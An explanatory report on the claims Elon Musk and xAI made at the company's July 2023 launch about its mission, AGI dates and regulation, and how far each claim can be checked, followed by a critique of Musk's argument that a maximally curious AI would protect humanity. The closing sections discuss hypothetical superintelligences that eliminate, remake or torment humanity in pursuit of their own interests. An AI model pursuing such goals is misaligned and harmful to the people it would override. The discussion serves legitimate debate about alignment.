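# What Elon Musk and xAI claimed at the company's July 2023 launch: its mission, the date of AGI, and regulation

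## The two July 2023 events and what counts as a checkable claim

xAI is the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX and at the time the owner of Twitter, announced on 12 July 2023. Between that Wednesday and the Friday he told the public what the company was for, why its AI would be safe, when AI would match human abilities and how governments ought to regulate it. He made most of these claims aloud, in two live events on Twitter Spaces, Twitter's feature for group audio conversations. The first was a conversation with two members of Congress on the evening of 12 July (the congressional Space). The second was xAI's own presentation on 14 July (the launch Space). Musk repeated himself a good deal from one to the other, and writers often quote them as if they were a single speech.

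### The website and the two conversations

The website came first. xAI (2023) opened it with one sentence of purpose, "The goal of xAI is to understand the true nature of the universe", and did not elaborate. *Elon Musk's xAI Generative AI Company Publicly Debuts* (2023), an article on the news site Voicebot, quotes Musk's tweet from the same day: "Announcing formation of @xAI to understand reality". Most of the remaining text on the website was about the staff. They had worked at DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Research, Microsoft Research, Tesla and the University of Toronto, and had contributed to methods such as the Adam optimizer, a widely used procedure for training neural networks. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, was advising them. The company was separate from X Corp, Twitter's parent, but would "work closely" with Twitter and Tesla. Readers can check who wrote the Adam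 paper, but they cannot look up how far a company has got with understanding the universe, and little on the page fell between these two kinds of claim.

The company was at most four months old and had no product. Its site named twelve men, Musk and eleven researchers and engineers. According to *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023), Musk and Jared Birchall, who runs the Musk family office, had incorporated a business called X.AI in Nevada in March. That month, Musk also signed an open letter that called on AI developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and of the rival start-up Inflection AI, told Metz and McBride that he looked "a little bit askance" at someone who signed a pause while speeding up his own effort. Hoffman was a competitor, but the launch did come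 less than six months after the letter.

Musk answered that complaint on Wednesday evening in a conversation with Ro Khanna, a California Democrat whose district includes Silicon Valley, and Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican who chaired the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Wasson and Cohen's Bloomberg preview listed a 7 pm start in New York and a planned length of about 45 minutes. The event ran for about an hour, and much of it was about China, according to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*, a CNBC report. Musk said that he would "press pause" on advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he had decided to "grow an AI in a good way".

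Friday's event started about ten minutes late. Musk told the audience that Twitter needed to "tweak the algorithm". *Elon Musk says xAI will examine universe, work with Twitter and Tesla* (Dang and Hu, 2023) explained this as a change to promote the chat to more users. It gave the event's length as 90 minutes, while Fortune (2023) gave it as nearly two hours. Audience figures vary more. Calcalist's *Elon Musk's new mission* gives about 30,000 listeners at the peak, PYMNTS's *Musk’s Giant-Killing AI Project Is Starting Small With Huge Goals* gives more than 40,000, and Tesla Mag's *Elon Musk Says xAI Aims for Safe AI* gives 1.2 million. The last number is probably a running total that includes people who played the recording afterwards. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's president, and Jack Dorsey, a former chief executive of Twitter, were among the live listeners, according to Fast Company Middle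 East.

Musk spoke first and made most of his case in a few minutes: the goal of a "good AGI", the safety of a curious AI and the need for a referee. The eleven others then introduced themselves, and Musk urged them to brag a little. He next addressed the complaint that the mission statement was vague, then moved on to dark energy, the absence of aliens, the life expectancy of the Earth and the amount of electricity that computers need to do what a brain does on a few watts. A colleague described how the company meant to work, with a small team and a lot of computing power per person, and mentioned a first release. Questions from listeners filled most of the remaining time and covered competition with OpenAI, the use of tweets as training data, "politically correct" chatbots, Vice President Kamala Harris, Tesla's chips and secret government demands for data. Late in the event, a member of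 the team asked Musk to summarise what he had said on Wednesday about regulation, and in his answer he gave 2029 as his guess for AGI. This is the best-known date from the launch, but Musk mentioned it in passing while discussing how much delay regulation might cause, and did not present it as a company plan.

The table shows which claims were made on which evening. The first column is based on NBC San Diego, Fox Business' *Elon Musk says ‘digital superintelligence’ could exist in 5–6 years* and an Epoch Times article that NTD carried. The second is based on a transcript of the launch Space.

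| Subject | Congressional Space, 12 July | Launch Space, 14 July |
|---|---|---|
| Why start a company | He would pause advanced AI if he could, and cannot | Better to be a participant than a spectator |
| Safety | A maximally curious AI will be "pro-humanity" | The same argument, with Mars as the example |
| Programming morality | Someone could turn the morality on its head | The same worry, as the "Waluigi problem" |
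| Dates | Digital superintelligence in roughly five or six years | AGI around 2029, give or take a year |
| Regulation | A few years of study, then oversight | A referee, with little delay to AGI |
| China | Beijing is interested in an international framework | Chinese leaders took his warnings to heart and will probably regulate |
| Products, tweets as data, public votes | | Launch Space only |

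The row of dates is the most confusing. The two forecasts concern different things, as the definitions below should make clear, but they look like the same forecast because five or six years from July 2023 is also around 2029.

### What survives of what they said

Only the recordings of the events, which Twitter hosted, can settle a disputed word. The most complete written record of the launch Space is a machine transcript on Readwise, a service for saving and annotating texts. It covers the whole event and has many errors, most of them harmless. Guodong Zhang, a member of the founding team, appears as "Squadron", and neural networks appear as "New York Networks". Musk also mentioned Waluigi, the villainous double of Luigi in Nintendo's Super Mario games; he meant that whoever builds a Luigi risks building a Waluigi as well. The transcript has him talking about making "the Ouija". Ray Kurzweil,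 the futurist whose 2029 forecast Musk endorsed, appears as "Roy Rayco".

More seriously, the software often failed to separate speakers, so one team member's account of his physics degree runs straight into Musk's account of his own interest in physics. In the transcript, Musk also answers the complaint that the mission was vague by saying that he does not disagree, but a moment later he says the mission is "actually really clear". He probably said that he did disagree, in which case quoting the transcript would reverse his meaning.

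The forum post *Elon Musk Announces xAI* summarizes the same event point by point. It is useful because it gives Kurzweil's name and the phrase "give or take a year" in readable form. The poster attributes the summary to xAI, but this is doubtful. The first bullet includes "I must say it is an impressive team", which is an odd thing for a company to write about itself, and the rest reads like a friendly listener's notes. The post is better used as a second account of the event than as an official statement.

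The congressional Space has a thinner written record, made up of news reports that quote Musk at some length but do not always agree. On the definition of superintelligence, NBC San Diego quotes him as saying that being smarter than "several humans" is a higher bar, while Fox Business has "the sum of all humans". Only the second makes sense, since he had just contrasted one human with all of them. The launch coverage has the same problem. PYMNTS quotes Musk comparing an AI powered by "10,000 GPUs" with a brain that runs on 10 watts, a gap of six orders of magnitude (a factor of a million). The transcript has "10 megawatts of GPUs", which is exactly a million times 10 watts. In the press from that week, the words inside quotation marks are often a reporter's paraphrase.

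Scott Alexander combined the two events more openly. His blog post *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) presents Musk's safety argument as one block quotation drawn from Wednesday's discussion and "a later followup". The quotation gives the Luigi sentence in clean English but does not show which evening Musk said it.

### Three terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI roughly as capable as people across most intellectual work. There is no agreed definition, and coverage of the launch used several. Dang and Hu described AGI as AI that can solve problems like a human. *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'* (McBride and Metz, 2023) described it as technology able to understand or learn the tasks that humans can. Calcalist's definition also included consciousness, which Musk had not mentioned. At the launch Space, Musk instead said that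 a system should not count as AGI until it has solved at least one fundamental question.

On Wednesday, Musk used the term "digital superintelligence", which he defined during the conversation with the congressmen as being smarter than any human at anything, though not necessarily smarter than all humans together. This is a more demanding standard than AGI as ordinarily defined. A system that did most intellectual work about as well as a competent person would count as AGI, even if the best chemists and novelists were still much better at their own work.

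Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Dezeen's *Elon Musk launches xAI startup "to understand reality"*, relaying Reuters, used the word too narrowly, to mean programming an AI to have morality, and presented Musk's curious AI as the alternative. A developer could try to align a system with a moral code, its users' instructions or a wish to learn about the universe, and in each case would have to ask whether training had instilled that goal. Musk was proposing a particular goal for alignment, which, as Alexander pointed out, leaves open how to instill it.

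### What makes a claim checkable

In this report, a claim is checkable if an outsider could tell, at some known time, whether it held. It must specify something that people outside the company can observe, a threshold for how much of it would be enough, and a date. Someone without a stake in the answer must also be able to judge it.

A claim that can't be checked usually lacks one of these parts. Musk predicted at the launch Space that the shortage of AI chips would give way to a shortage of voltage transformers in about a year and of electricity within about two. The prediction has dates, and people track both markets, but it doesn't define a shortage, so longer delivery times for transformers might or might not count. He also said that xAI would train on public tweets and not on anything private. That distinction is fairly clear, but the evidence is inside the company, so an outsider would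 need an audit or a leak to check the claim.

The kind of claim also matters. An aim is what a speaker hopes for, a forecast is what he expects to happen, and a commitment is what he promises to do. A forecast can turn out wrong through no fault of the speaker's, but only the speaker can break a commitment. An aim is very hard to fail at, because the speaker can always answer "not yet". Calcalist's coverage shows how easily a forecast can be reported as an aim. Musk said that 2029 was roughly his guess too for when anybody would build AGI. Calcalist reported in its subheading that xAI aimed to develop full AGI by 2029, and in its text that Musk estimated "they" would have done so. If Google or OpenAI built AGI in 2029 and xAI did not, Musk's forecast would be right and Calcalist's version of it wrong.

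A hedge also changes how a claim can be checked. On Wednesday Musk said "I would be surprised if there is not digital superintelligence" in roughly five or six years. This forecast is fairly confident but leaves room for error. If superintelligence does not arrive by then, that would count against his judgment but would not quite make the sentence false, because he said only that he would be surprised.

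Musk and xAI made few commitments at the launch. One listener asked Musk to promise that he would tell the public if the US government sent xAI a secret national security demand, even if the law forbade him to. Musk replied that it would depend on the gravity of the situation, and that he would risk prison if the public good were at stake "in a significant way". The listener said that this was good enough for him. The commitment is weak because Musk alone decides when the condition applies, and if he stayed silent, the public would not know that there had been anything to disclose.

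The promise about a first release looks much easier to test, but its meaning depends on punctuation that software added to the transcript. An unnamed team member says, "We're already working on the first release, hopefully, a couple of weeks or so." His next sentence is about sharing a bit more information. As punctuated, this means he expected a product by about the end of July 2023. If the first sentence instead ends after "release", he was saying that xAI hoped to share more information in a couple of weeks, which is how the forum summary reports it. The summary's reading is more natural for a company that Musk called "really embryonic" the same afternoon.

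If the sentence refers to a release, it can be checked, because a release is observable and the date is near enough. "Release" still needs a threshold, since a preview for a few invited users is different from a public product. A later story in Fortune (2023) reported that Musk announced the first AI, for a "select group", only on 3 November, so on this reading the claim clearly failed. If the sentence refers only to news about a release, anyone with a web browser could check it, but a single post would be enough to meet it. Either way, "hopefully" makes the sentence a hope with a rough date, and it would be harsh to call a delay a broken promise.

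"Understand the universe" meets none of the requirements for a checkable claim. It names no discovery, instrument or other sign that would show whether xAI was succeeding. It leaves unclear whether the AI or its users are to do the understanding, and it gives no amount or date. Physicists could judge a particular result, but the slogan doesn't specify one. Musk did mention a possible test in passing when he asked where the computer's solution was to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. Mathematicians could check a proof of it. But he offered it as an example of what a machine must do before it deserves the name AGI, and he gave no date by which xAI or anyone else would produce a proof.

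## The mission to "understand the true nature of the universe"

In April 2023, before xAI's public launch, Musk told Fox News that he was working on "TruthGPT", a rival to ChatGPT that would seek "maximum truth" and "the nature of the universe", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI aims to find out* (2023). By July, xAI's website presented understanding the universe as the company's goal rather than the AI's. In his opening remarks at the launch Space, Musk said he wanted a good AGI built "with the overarching purpose of just trying to understand the universe", which could mean the purpose of the AGI or of the people building it.

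Just after the founders introduced themselves, someone remarked that there had been a lot of discussion of the vision statement, and that it was "vague and ambitious and not concrete enough". CMSWire, a trade publication, attributed the remark to an attendee, but it probably came from one of the founders, relaying what others had been writing, because the floor was not yet open to the public.

Musk probably disagreed with the complaint that the mission was vague, although the machine transcript on Readwise has him agreeing. The transcript's next sentence reads "I understand your voice is the entire purpose of physics", which must be an error for something like "understanding the universe is the entire purpose of physics". The software could easily have made another error just before it, turning "I do disagree" into "I don't disagree", and CMSWire reported that Musk "countered" the remark.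 Either way, he was clearly arguing that the goal isn't vague, because physics exists to understand the universe.

Musk was right that everyone recognises the subject, but physicists are judged on specific projects, not on the purpose of physics. A research group proposes to measure some quantity to some precision, or to prove some theorem, and its reviewers can see a few years later whether it did. Musk named the field but no such project. He then offered a shorter version of the mission, "what the hell is really going on", a joke that South China Morning Post picked up from Reuters. According to Metz (2023), Musk and his staff spoke "in lofty terms". That is fair, but they also explained the mission in four different ways, some much easier to test than others.

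### Four explanations from the launch

Musk explained the mission by listing open questions. He mentioned the nature of gravity and dark energy, the unexplained cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. (The Decoder reported that he had named dark matter, which is a different problem, about unseen mass.) He spent longest on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a universe almost 14 billion years old shows no sign of aliens. By this account, xAI was trying to build a machine that answers such questions.

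xAI's mathematicians were the most specific about how to pursue this mission. Christian Szegedy had spent seven years trying to create an AI as good at mathematics as any human, and he thought that deep reasoning was crucial for "our first steps to understanding the universe". Tony Wu wanted to combine Minerva, a model he had helped build at Google that outscored the average student on high-school exams, with earlier software that translates ordinary mathematical prose into formal statements a computer can check. A third member of the team said that current models imitate their training data, and that xAI wanted models that make their own discoveries.

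Whether anyone could say that xAI had failed at this depends on the question. For the Riemann hypothesis, which Musk mentioned, there is already a good procedure for judging an answer. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof, and pays only if the proof has been published, two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. Dark energy is harder, because an AI could propose a theory within hours, but astronomers would still need years of observations to find out whether it was true. The Fermi paradox may never have a confirmed answer, since the evidence would have to come from a signal that nobody has received. Musk said that perhaps none of the current explanations is right. Physicists also already use AI systems as assistants, so somebody would have to decide how much of a result to credit to the machine. An outsider could deal with these difficulties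 given a named question and a date, but Musk gave no date for any of the several questions he named.

Musk also used the phrase to describe the aim the AI should have. He talked of growing an AI "with that ambition", to be curious and to look for the truth, and he believed that such an AI would be safe for people. In this sense, xAI would fail if its AI turned out to have some other aim, which would be hard to see from outside. A chatbot that writes whatever its users ask for doesn't behave much like a system pursuing its own curiosity, and paying customers would complain if it did. Good answers to scientific questions prove little about its aim, since a system trained only to please its users would also try to get them right. A researcher could give the model free time and computing power and watch whether it looks for things it doesn't know, or xAI could publish what it rewards in training,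 but nobody at the launch proposed either.

Another founder applied the phrase to xAI's own technology. "We aren't just supposed to build, we're also supposed to understand", he said, referring to the science of neural networks, which often behave in ways their makers can't explain. The next speaker was almost certainly Greg Yang, a mathematician who had come from Microsoft Research, although the transcript doesn't label him. He said that a large network without its non-linearities (the steps that let it do more than multiply and add) is roughly a problem in random matrix theory, the mathematics of large tables of random numbers. Random matrices also appear in gauge theory and high-energy physics, so he hoped that work on neural networks might give physicists new ways to think about quantum gravity. He added that this was speculative and that he had nothing concrete to say. Late in the event,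 a team member gave a more practical reason for the same research, saying that aerospace engineers probably couldn't build a safe rocket without understanding how it works.

This is the easiest of the four explanations to turn into a test. If xAI released one model after another and published nothing about how they work, it would have failed by its own conduct, and no one would need to wait for scientific discoveries to judge that. Outsiders could count the papers and try to reproduce the results. The team gave no number, but even one substantial paper a year would have been a real commitment.

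The last explanation of the mission was that xAI also wanted to make it easy for the public to understand the universe, as one founder told the audience. Another speaker, possibly Musk, agreed: "We're not going to understand the universe and not tell anyone." Manuel Kroiss, an engineer from DeepMind, hoped to build tools that would let people do their own research. Near the end, a colleague compared AI to the printing press and talked about freeing it from "paid subscription services" and political censorship.

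About 117 million people used the AI features of Grok, xAI's chatbot, in March 2026, up from 89 million in December. These figures don't show whether Grok improves its users' understanding. A fair test would compare what people believe about a subject before and after using Grok, with a control group that uses a search engine or a rival product. xAI would fail if its users came away knowing less. The company now also sells a subscription, SuperGrok, in three tiers that offer increasing access. This probably doesn't break a promise, since the speaker was describing an ideal and never said the service would be free.

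xAI could satisfy one of the four explanations of its mission without satisfying the others. It could run a popular chatbot and learn nothing about dark energy, or publish excellent work on neural networks while its own AI had no curiosity. Nobody at the launch said which explanation mattered most, so xAI could present progress on any one of them as progress on the mission, and a critic would have to show failure on all four to call the mission a failure.

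### The wording in 2026

The phrase reached its largest audience after xAI was no longer independent. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took xAI over in February 2026 and sold shares to the public that June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for the sale, gives the combined company's mission on the first page of its summary. The mission is to build the systems and technologies needed to make life multiplanetary, understand "the true nature of the universe" and carry the light of consciousness to the stars. SpaceX (2026) printed the same sentence in a factsheet for investors. The sale raised about $85.7 billion before costs, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026).

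SpaceX's mission keeps the phrase "the true nature of the universe" from 2023 but changes the goal. xAI's goal was to understand that nature, while SpaceX's mission is to build the systems and technologies needed to understand it, which a company could do even if no understanding followed. Elsewhere in the prospectus, SpaceX words the aim differently again.

| Date | Where | What there is to do |
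|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Musk on Fox News | Build an AI that seeks "the nature of the universe" |
| 12 July 2023 | xAI's website | "Understand the true nature of the universe" |
| 14 July 2023 | Launch Space | Find out "what the hell is really going on" |
| June 2026 | Prospectus, mission | Build the systems and technologies necessary to understand it |
| June 2026 | Prospectus, definition of Grok | "Advance humanity's understanding of the universe" through truth-seeking AI |
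| June 2026 | Prospectus, overview | "Understand and explain what the universe appears to be doing" |

The last row is the most surprising because SpaceX adds that it means to do this "as accurately as current knowledge allows". In 2023 Musk complained that people think they understand things when they don't, and he wanted an AI that would go beyond what is known. Explaining what the universe appears to be doing, within the limits of current knowledge, is what a good encyclopedia does. That would be a respectable goal for a chatbot, and an outsider could test it by checking Grok's explanations against the scientific literature, but it is far more modest than the sentence a few paragraphs above it. Whoever drafted the overview may have wanted to define "truth-seeking" in a way that lawyers could accept. The definition of Grok also no longer mentions curiosity, which Musk always paired with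 truth-seeking in 2023.

SpaceX told investors that pursuing its mission as a whole "drives our decision-making and forms the foundation of our business plan". This is hard to see in its plans for the AI business. SpaceX lists seven growth strategies for AI: to earn more from its consumer products, to earn more from X (formerly Twitter), to win more business and government customers, to build more power and computing capacity on Earth, to put computing into orbit, to make its own chips and to launch "digital human augmentation". Several of these might help scientists, but none is a plan to do scientific research. SpaceX also estimates a $26.5 trillion market for AI and divides it into infrastructure, subscriptions, advertising and business applications, with no category for scientific research. City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions* (2026) made a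 complaint about SpaceX that critics had made about xAI three years earlier.

SpaceX's spending on AI is a poor guide to how much science it intends to do. Capital spending on the AI business rose from $463 million in 2023 to $12.7 billion in 2025. In the first three months of 2026 it was $7.7 billion, about three-quarters of SpaceX's capital spending that quarter. SpaceX expected to spend part of the proceeds of its share sale on more computing for AI, alongside rockets and satellites. A machine that answers deep questions will need a great deal of computing power, but the same computers also run a chatbot, make videos and serve customers who rent them. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to let Anthropic, a rival AI developer, use about 325,000 Nvidia processors for $1.25 billion a month. That is about $15 billion a year, compared with the $3.2 billion in revenue that the whole AI business made in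 2025.

### What could hold a company to its mission

A company can write its purpose into its charter, but most American charters permit any lawful business and don't state a mission. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had started as a Nevada benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh the public good alongside profit, and had given up this status by 9 May 2024. The status would have given shareholders some grounds to ask whether xAI was benefiting the public, but it would not have obliged the company to make discoveries about the universe.

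Musk's voting power limits what a charter could do at SpaceX. He expected to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the share sale, enough to decide any shareholder vote, which would normally include a vote to change the charter. He knew that a founding purpose can give way. At the launch Space he described OpenAI, which he had helped to found as an open-source nonprofit, as now closed and "voracious for profit", and he hoped that xAI would not turn out even worse.

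A contract is stronger than a charter because the other party has an interest in enforcing it. For example, SpaceX has an option to buy Cursor, the maker of a programming tool, and will owe it a $1.5 billion termination fee and another $8.5 billion in deferred charges if it decides to end the agreement. Contracts for scientific work can have exact terms too. A foundation could pay SpaceX to work on a named problem for a year and withhold the last instalment until independent referees had read the report. Nobody can enforce the mission statement this way, because Musk addressed it to the general public, who have no such agreement with SpaceX.

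Investors have more protection than the public. A company that sells shares on the strength of a false statement in its registration document may have to compensate the buyers if the statement was material, meaning that it would have mattered to a reasonable investor. American courts don't count "puffery" as material, because it is praise or optimism so general that no reasonable investor would rely on it. The federal appeals court in New York applied this idea in 2009 in *ECA v. JP Morgan Chase*, a suit by shareholders who said that the bank had misled them about its dealings with Enron. They pointed to its assurances about its integrity and disciplined risk management. The judges held that such statements were too general to rely on, and observed that almost every investment bank makes them.

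Musk has won a case on the same ground. In August 2024 Alvin Hellerstein, a federal judge in Manhattan, dismissed a suit by people who had lost money on Dogecoin, a cryptocurrency that Musk had promoted on Twitter and called the future currency of Earth. Hellerstein found Musk's statements "aspirational and puffery", not factual claims that could be shown to be false. Neither case was about xAI, but its mission to understand the true nature of the universe is more like Musk's claim about Dogecoin than like a sales figure. A shareholder who sued SpaceX for failing to achieve that mission would almost certainly lose. SpaceX's bylaws also send certain shareholder claims to arbitration, so such a dispute might never reach a judge.

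The doctrine doesn't protect every statement around the mission sentence. SpaceX told investors that it had brought its first Memphis computing cluster into operation in 122 days, and that Grok had reached the front rank on a science benchmark sooner after its first release than other leading developers had reported for their own models. These are statements of fact, so if they were false and mattered to the price, SpaceX couldn't defend them as optimism. The mission sentence carries the least legal risk in the prospectus, but it would have carried more if SpaceX had attached a result and a date to it.

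A company can also commit itself informally by publishing a number every year. SpaceX already does this for much of its business, reporting tonnes launched into orbit, launches, and subscribers to Starlink, its satellite internet service. The only operating figure for AI in the same summary tables is the electrical capacity of its computers, an input, which stood at one gigawatt in March 2026. An equivalent for the mission might be the number of results each year that independent experts have accepted and in which Grok played a documented part. The figure would be small and people would argue about it, but they could see whether it was growing.

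### Musk's pay and the colony on Mars

SpaceX's board has set a threshold for the first part of the mission, which shows how a grand aim can be given one. On 13 January 2026 the board granted Musk 1 billion restricted shares. He earns them in 15 equal parts as the company's market value passes a series of marks from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion, but only if SpaceX has also established a permanent colony on Mars with at least one million inhabitants. Fortune (2026) said the structure read more like science fiction than a corporate pay package.

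The condition is well made, because people can count a colony's inhabitants and a million is a definite number. It has two weaknesses. It sets no deadline, so Musk can go decades without earning the shares even if the company hasn't failed at anything. The board also certifies the result, and Musk will have the votes to elect a majority of the board. He benefits from the award even before the colony exists, since he can vote the shares before he earns them.

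The board made this grant about three weeks before the takeover of xAI, so it is unsurprising that the grant contains nothing about AI. Musk's second award is more revealing, because it began at xAI. In November 2025 xAI granted him shares that depended on the company's valuation. SpaceX took the award over, and on 23 March 2026 replaced it with about 302 million of its own restricted shares. The new award has valuation targets and also requires SpaceX to complete data centres away from the Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of compute a year. On its face, that is a thousand times the 100 gigawatts a year that the prospectus elsewhere gives as the company's long-term ambition for orbit.

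Seven weeks after the merger, SpaceX held an award from the company whose stated goal was to understand the universe. It decided that a valuation target alone was not enough and added a concrete one, computing capacity in space. The two awards together would be worth about $760 billion at their highest market-value targets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Could Earn $760 Billion From His SpaceX Pay Packages* (2026), and neither depends on a discovery. The other two senior executives' awards don't either. Gwynne Shotwell, the president, earns her stock options by staying with the company, and Bret Johnsen, the finance chief, earns his largest set as operating profits accumulate.

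Nobody could write a pay condition for the whole of understanding the universe, just as nobody could write one for extending the light of consciousness to the stars, but a condition could cover part of it. The board did this for "multiplanetary" by picking one colony and one number. The Clay institute's rules for the Riemann hypothesis would have served in the same way for the scientific part, and Musk himself had chosen that problem as an example of what a real AGI ought to solve.

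### What Grok has found out

The only scientific evidence SpaceX gives for Grok's abilities is its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Grok matched the leading models on it within two years of its first release in November 2023, which was quick for a new company. But experts write and check the questions, and a question is included only once they agree on the answer, so even a perfect score would show only that a model can give answers experts already know.

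SpaceX also gives investors a list of ten achievements it considers historic, from the first private liquid-fuelled rocket to reach orbit, in 2008, to a gigawatt-scale AI training cluster in 2026. All ten are feats of engineering. SpaceX was about to ask the public for tens of billions of dollars, so it had good reason to mention a scientific discovery by Grok if it had a convincing one. Since it presents the list as a selection, the omission suggests but doesn't prove that it had none.

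The best outside evidence for Grok comes from Paata Ivanisvili, a mathematician at the University of California, Irvine. In January 2026 he wrote on X that a pre-release version, Grok 4.20, had found a new Bellman function for a problem he had been working on with a student. Bellman functions are tools for proving how large or small certain quantities can be, and specialists can spend a long time looking for the right one. This is the right sort of confirmation, because Ivanisvili knows the field and doesn't work for xAI, and other mathematicians can check the formula on paper. But the result is narrow and concerns pure mathematics, and a specialist chose the problem and recognised the answer. It doesn't help explain gravity or dark energy, but it supports the founders' more modest hope in 2023 of an AI that helps researchers.

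Musk has since made much bigger claims, with dates. When xAI presented Grok 4 in a livestream in July 2025, he said he expected Grok to discover useful new technologies "no later than next year", and perhaps by the end of 2025. He thought it might discover new physics in 2026 and almost certainly would within two years. These forecasts come closer to being checkable than anything said about the mission at xAI's launch. The deadline for new technologies is the end of 2026, and the deadline for new physics is July 2027.

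The thresholds are still loose. Engineers use AI systems every day, and xAI could probably find some component or piece of code to count as a useful new technology if it were free to choose. "New physics" is a more definite threshold, because physicists use the term for a phenomenon or law that existing theories don't cover. Discovering one would take an experiment, or at least a prediction that an experiment could test, and would be difficult to fake. Ivanisvili's function is neither new technology nor new physics. If no physicist outside the company can point to a new law or phenomenon that Grok found by the end of July 2027, the forecast will have failed, and Musk will have much less room to excuse it than usual because he said "almost certainly."

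### A mission as a direction

Few companies expect anyone to check whether they are fulfilling their mission. A mission gives staff direction, helps recruit good people, and is supposed to stay true as the products change. xAI's founders described theirs in similar terms at the launch. One called a machine that helps people understand the universe "the North Star", and another liked the "aspirational aspect" of the statement.

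There is some evidence that the mission attracted the team. Igor Babuschkin, who had been a physicist at CERN before he turned to AI, said he had always been passionate about understanding the universe. Ross Nordeen, an engineer who had worked at Tesla, was excited about the mission and "the most fundamental questions in science and engineering". Others had different reasons for joining. Kyle Kosic feared that a couple of companies would monopolise AI, and Toby Pohlen looked forward to making useful products. They were all speaking on the company's behalf, with their new employer listening, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence. In Musk's own story about recruiting, the attraction was the work itself. He said that the head of the materials team shared by Tesla and SpaceX had left Apple because he could work on electric cars and rockets at once.

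A vague mission has another advantage. If xAI had committed to a particular problem in 2023, it might have chosen badly, since nobody then knew what AI systems would be good at. A numerical target can also corrupt the work, because a company that promised twenty discoveries a year would have reason to count lesser results as discoveries.

These are good reasons for keeping a mission general, and they would be enough if SpaceX had claimed only to have an inspiring slogan. But SpaceX told investors that the mission drives its decisions, so it should have made at least one choice that it would not have made just to earn money. For instance, it might give physicists free time on its computers, or keep a model from paying customers for a few months and use it on an open problem. SpaceX was training Grok-5 in Memphis in June 2026, but that doesn't qualify, because any company selling a chatbot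 would be training its next model.

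## The argument that a curious AI would protect humanity

At the launch, Musk presented xAI's mission as a way to make AI safe as well as a purpose for the company. Two days earlier, he had told the congressmen that he had been reluctant to work on AI at all because he worried about "the immense power of a digital superintelligence". Despite that worry, he expected a superintelligence from xAI to leave people alive because it would find them interesting.

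### Musk's argument in four steps

According to NBC San Diego, Musk said on Wednesday that an AI trying to understand the universe would be "pro-humanity" because humanity is "much more interesting than not humanity". He repeated the line on Friday. In *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*, Shin (2023) quotes him as saying that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together are probably not as interesting as humanity. He added that he was a huge fan of Mars but found it much less interesting than "Earth with humans on it". He had probably made the same comparison on Wednesday, because the merged quotation on Astral Codex Ten includes the words "Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars", which he did not use on Friday.

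Musk never laid the argument out in order, but it seems to have four premises:

1. xAI can make an AI maximally curious, and the AI will stay that way once it is far more intelligent than people.
2. A curious superintelligence will find a universe with humanity in it more interesting than one without.
3. It will preserve what it finds interesting.
4. Programming morality into an AI is worse, because someone has to choose the morality and someone can later invert it.

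Musk needs the first three claims to conclude that a curious AI would be safe. The fourth only compares two designs, so it could be true even if both were dangerous. He was modest about the argument, calling it "my sort of theory" and, according to Alexander's quotation, the best thing he could come up with.

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied on 17 July 2023 that he felt deep affection for the plan but that it wouldn't work and would be bad if it did.

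### More interesting than what?

Musk compared people with rocks, and people are easily more interesting. But a superintelligence could turn both into something else. Alexander asked whether humans are more interesting than sentient lizard-people, and suspected that after a thousand years of studying human flourishing, an AI would want to see the lizard-people.

Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the same problem with Musk in February 2026, in his interview *Elon Musk*. Musk first said that humans are more interesting than rocks. When Patel pressed him, he argued that eliminating humanity would free up enough material for only a tiny number of extra robots or solar cells, and that a large number of identical robots isn't very interesting anyway. The AI would also lose all the information in humanity, he said, and would never see how people might have developed.

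I think this is the best argument Musk has made for his plan. The Earth catches only about one two-billionth of the sun's light, so an AI with plans for space could leave the whole planet alone and lose almost nothing. His remarks about aliens at the launch Space also support the argument. If consciousness is as rare as he suspects, an AI that destroyed humanity might have no other example within reach to study.

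Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, pointed out that the robots need not be identical, since an AI that cared about variety could make them different from one another. He also thought that Musk was comparing humanity with trivial alternatives, whereas a system that maximises something would compare humanity with the best alternative available. The AI might also remake humanity to be as interesting to it as possible, and the people who lived through that would probably not enjoy it.

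An AI would give up little by sparing the Earth, which partly answers this objection. It would have to rank humans above whatever else it could make from one small planet, not above everything it could make anywhere. But Musk's only argument that it would do so is that he himself finds people interesting.

An AI's idea of what is interesting might also be very different from Musk's. Alexander imagined that if the least predictable thing about people were how their fingerprints form, the AI might grow a trillion fingers in vats. A formal definition of interest could go wrong too. In information theory, a random string of letters contains more information than a novel of the same length, because the random string can't be compressed. An AI that measured interest this way would prefer random noise to people.

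### Interest is not the same as protection

Alexander objected that scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies rarely benefit. The objection holds even if Musk is right that humanity would fascinate a superintelligence. The AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or it might make half of humanity flourish and keep the other half miserable as a control group. Shin thought of Harlan Ellison's 1967 story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a computer destroys humanity but keeps five people alive to torture them.

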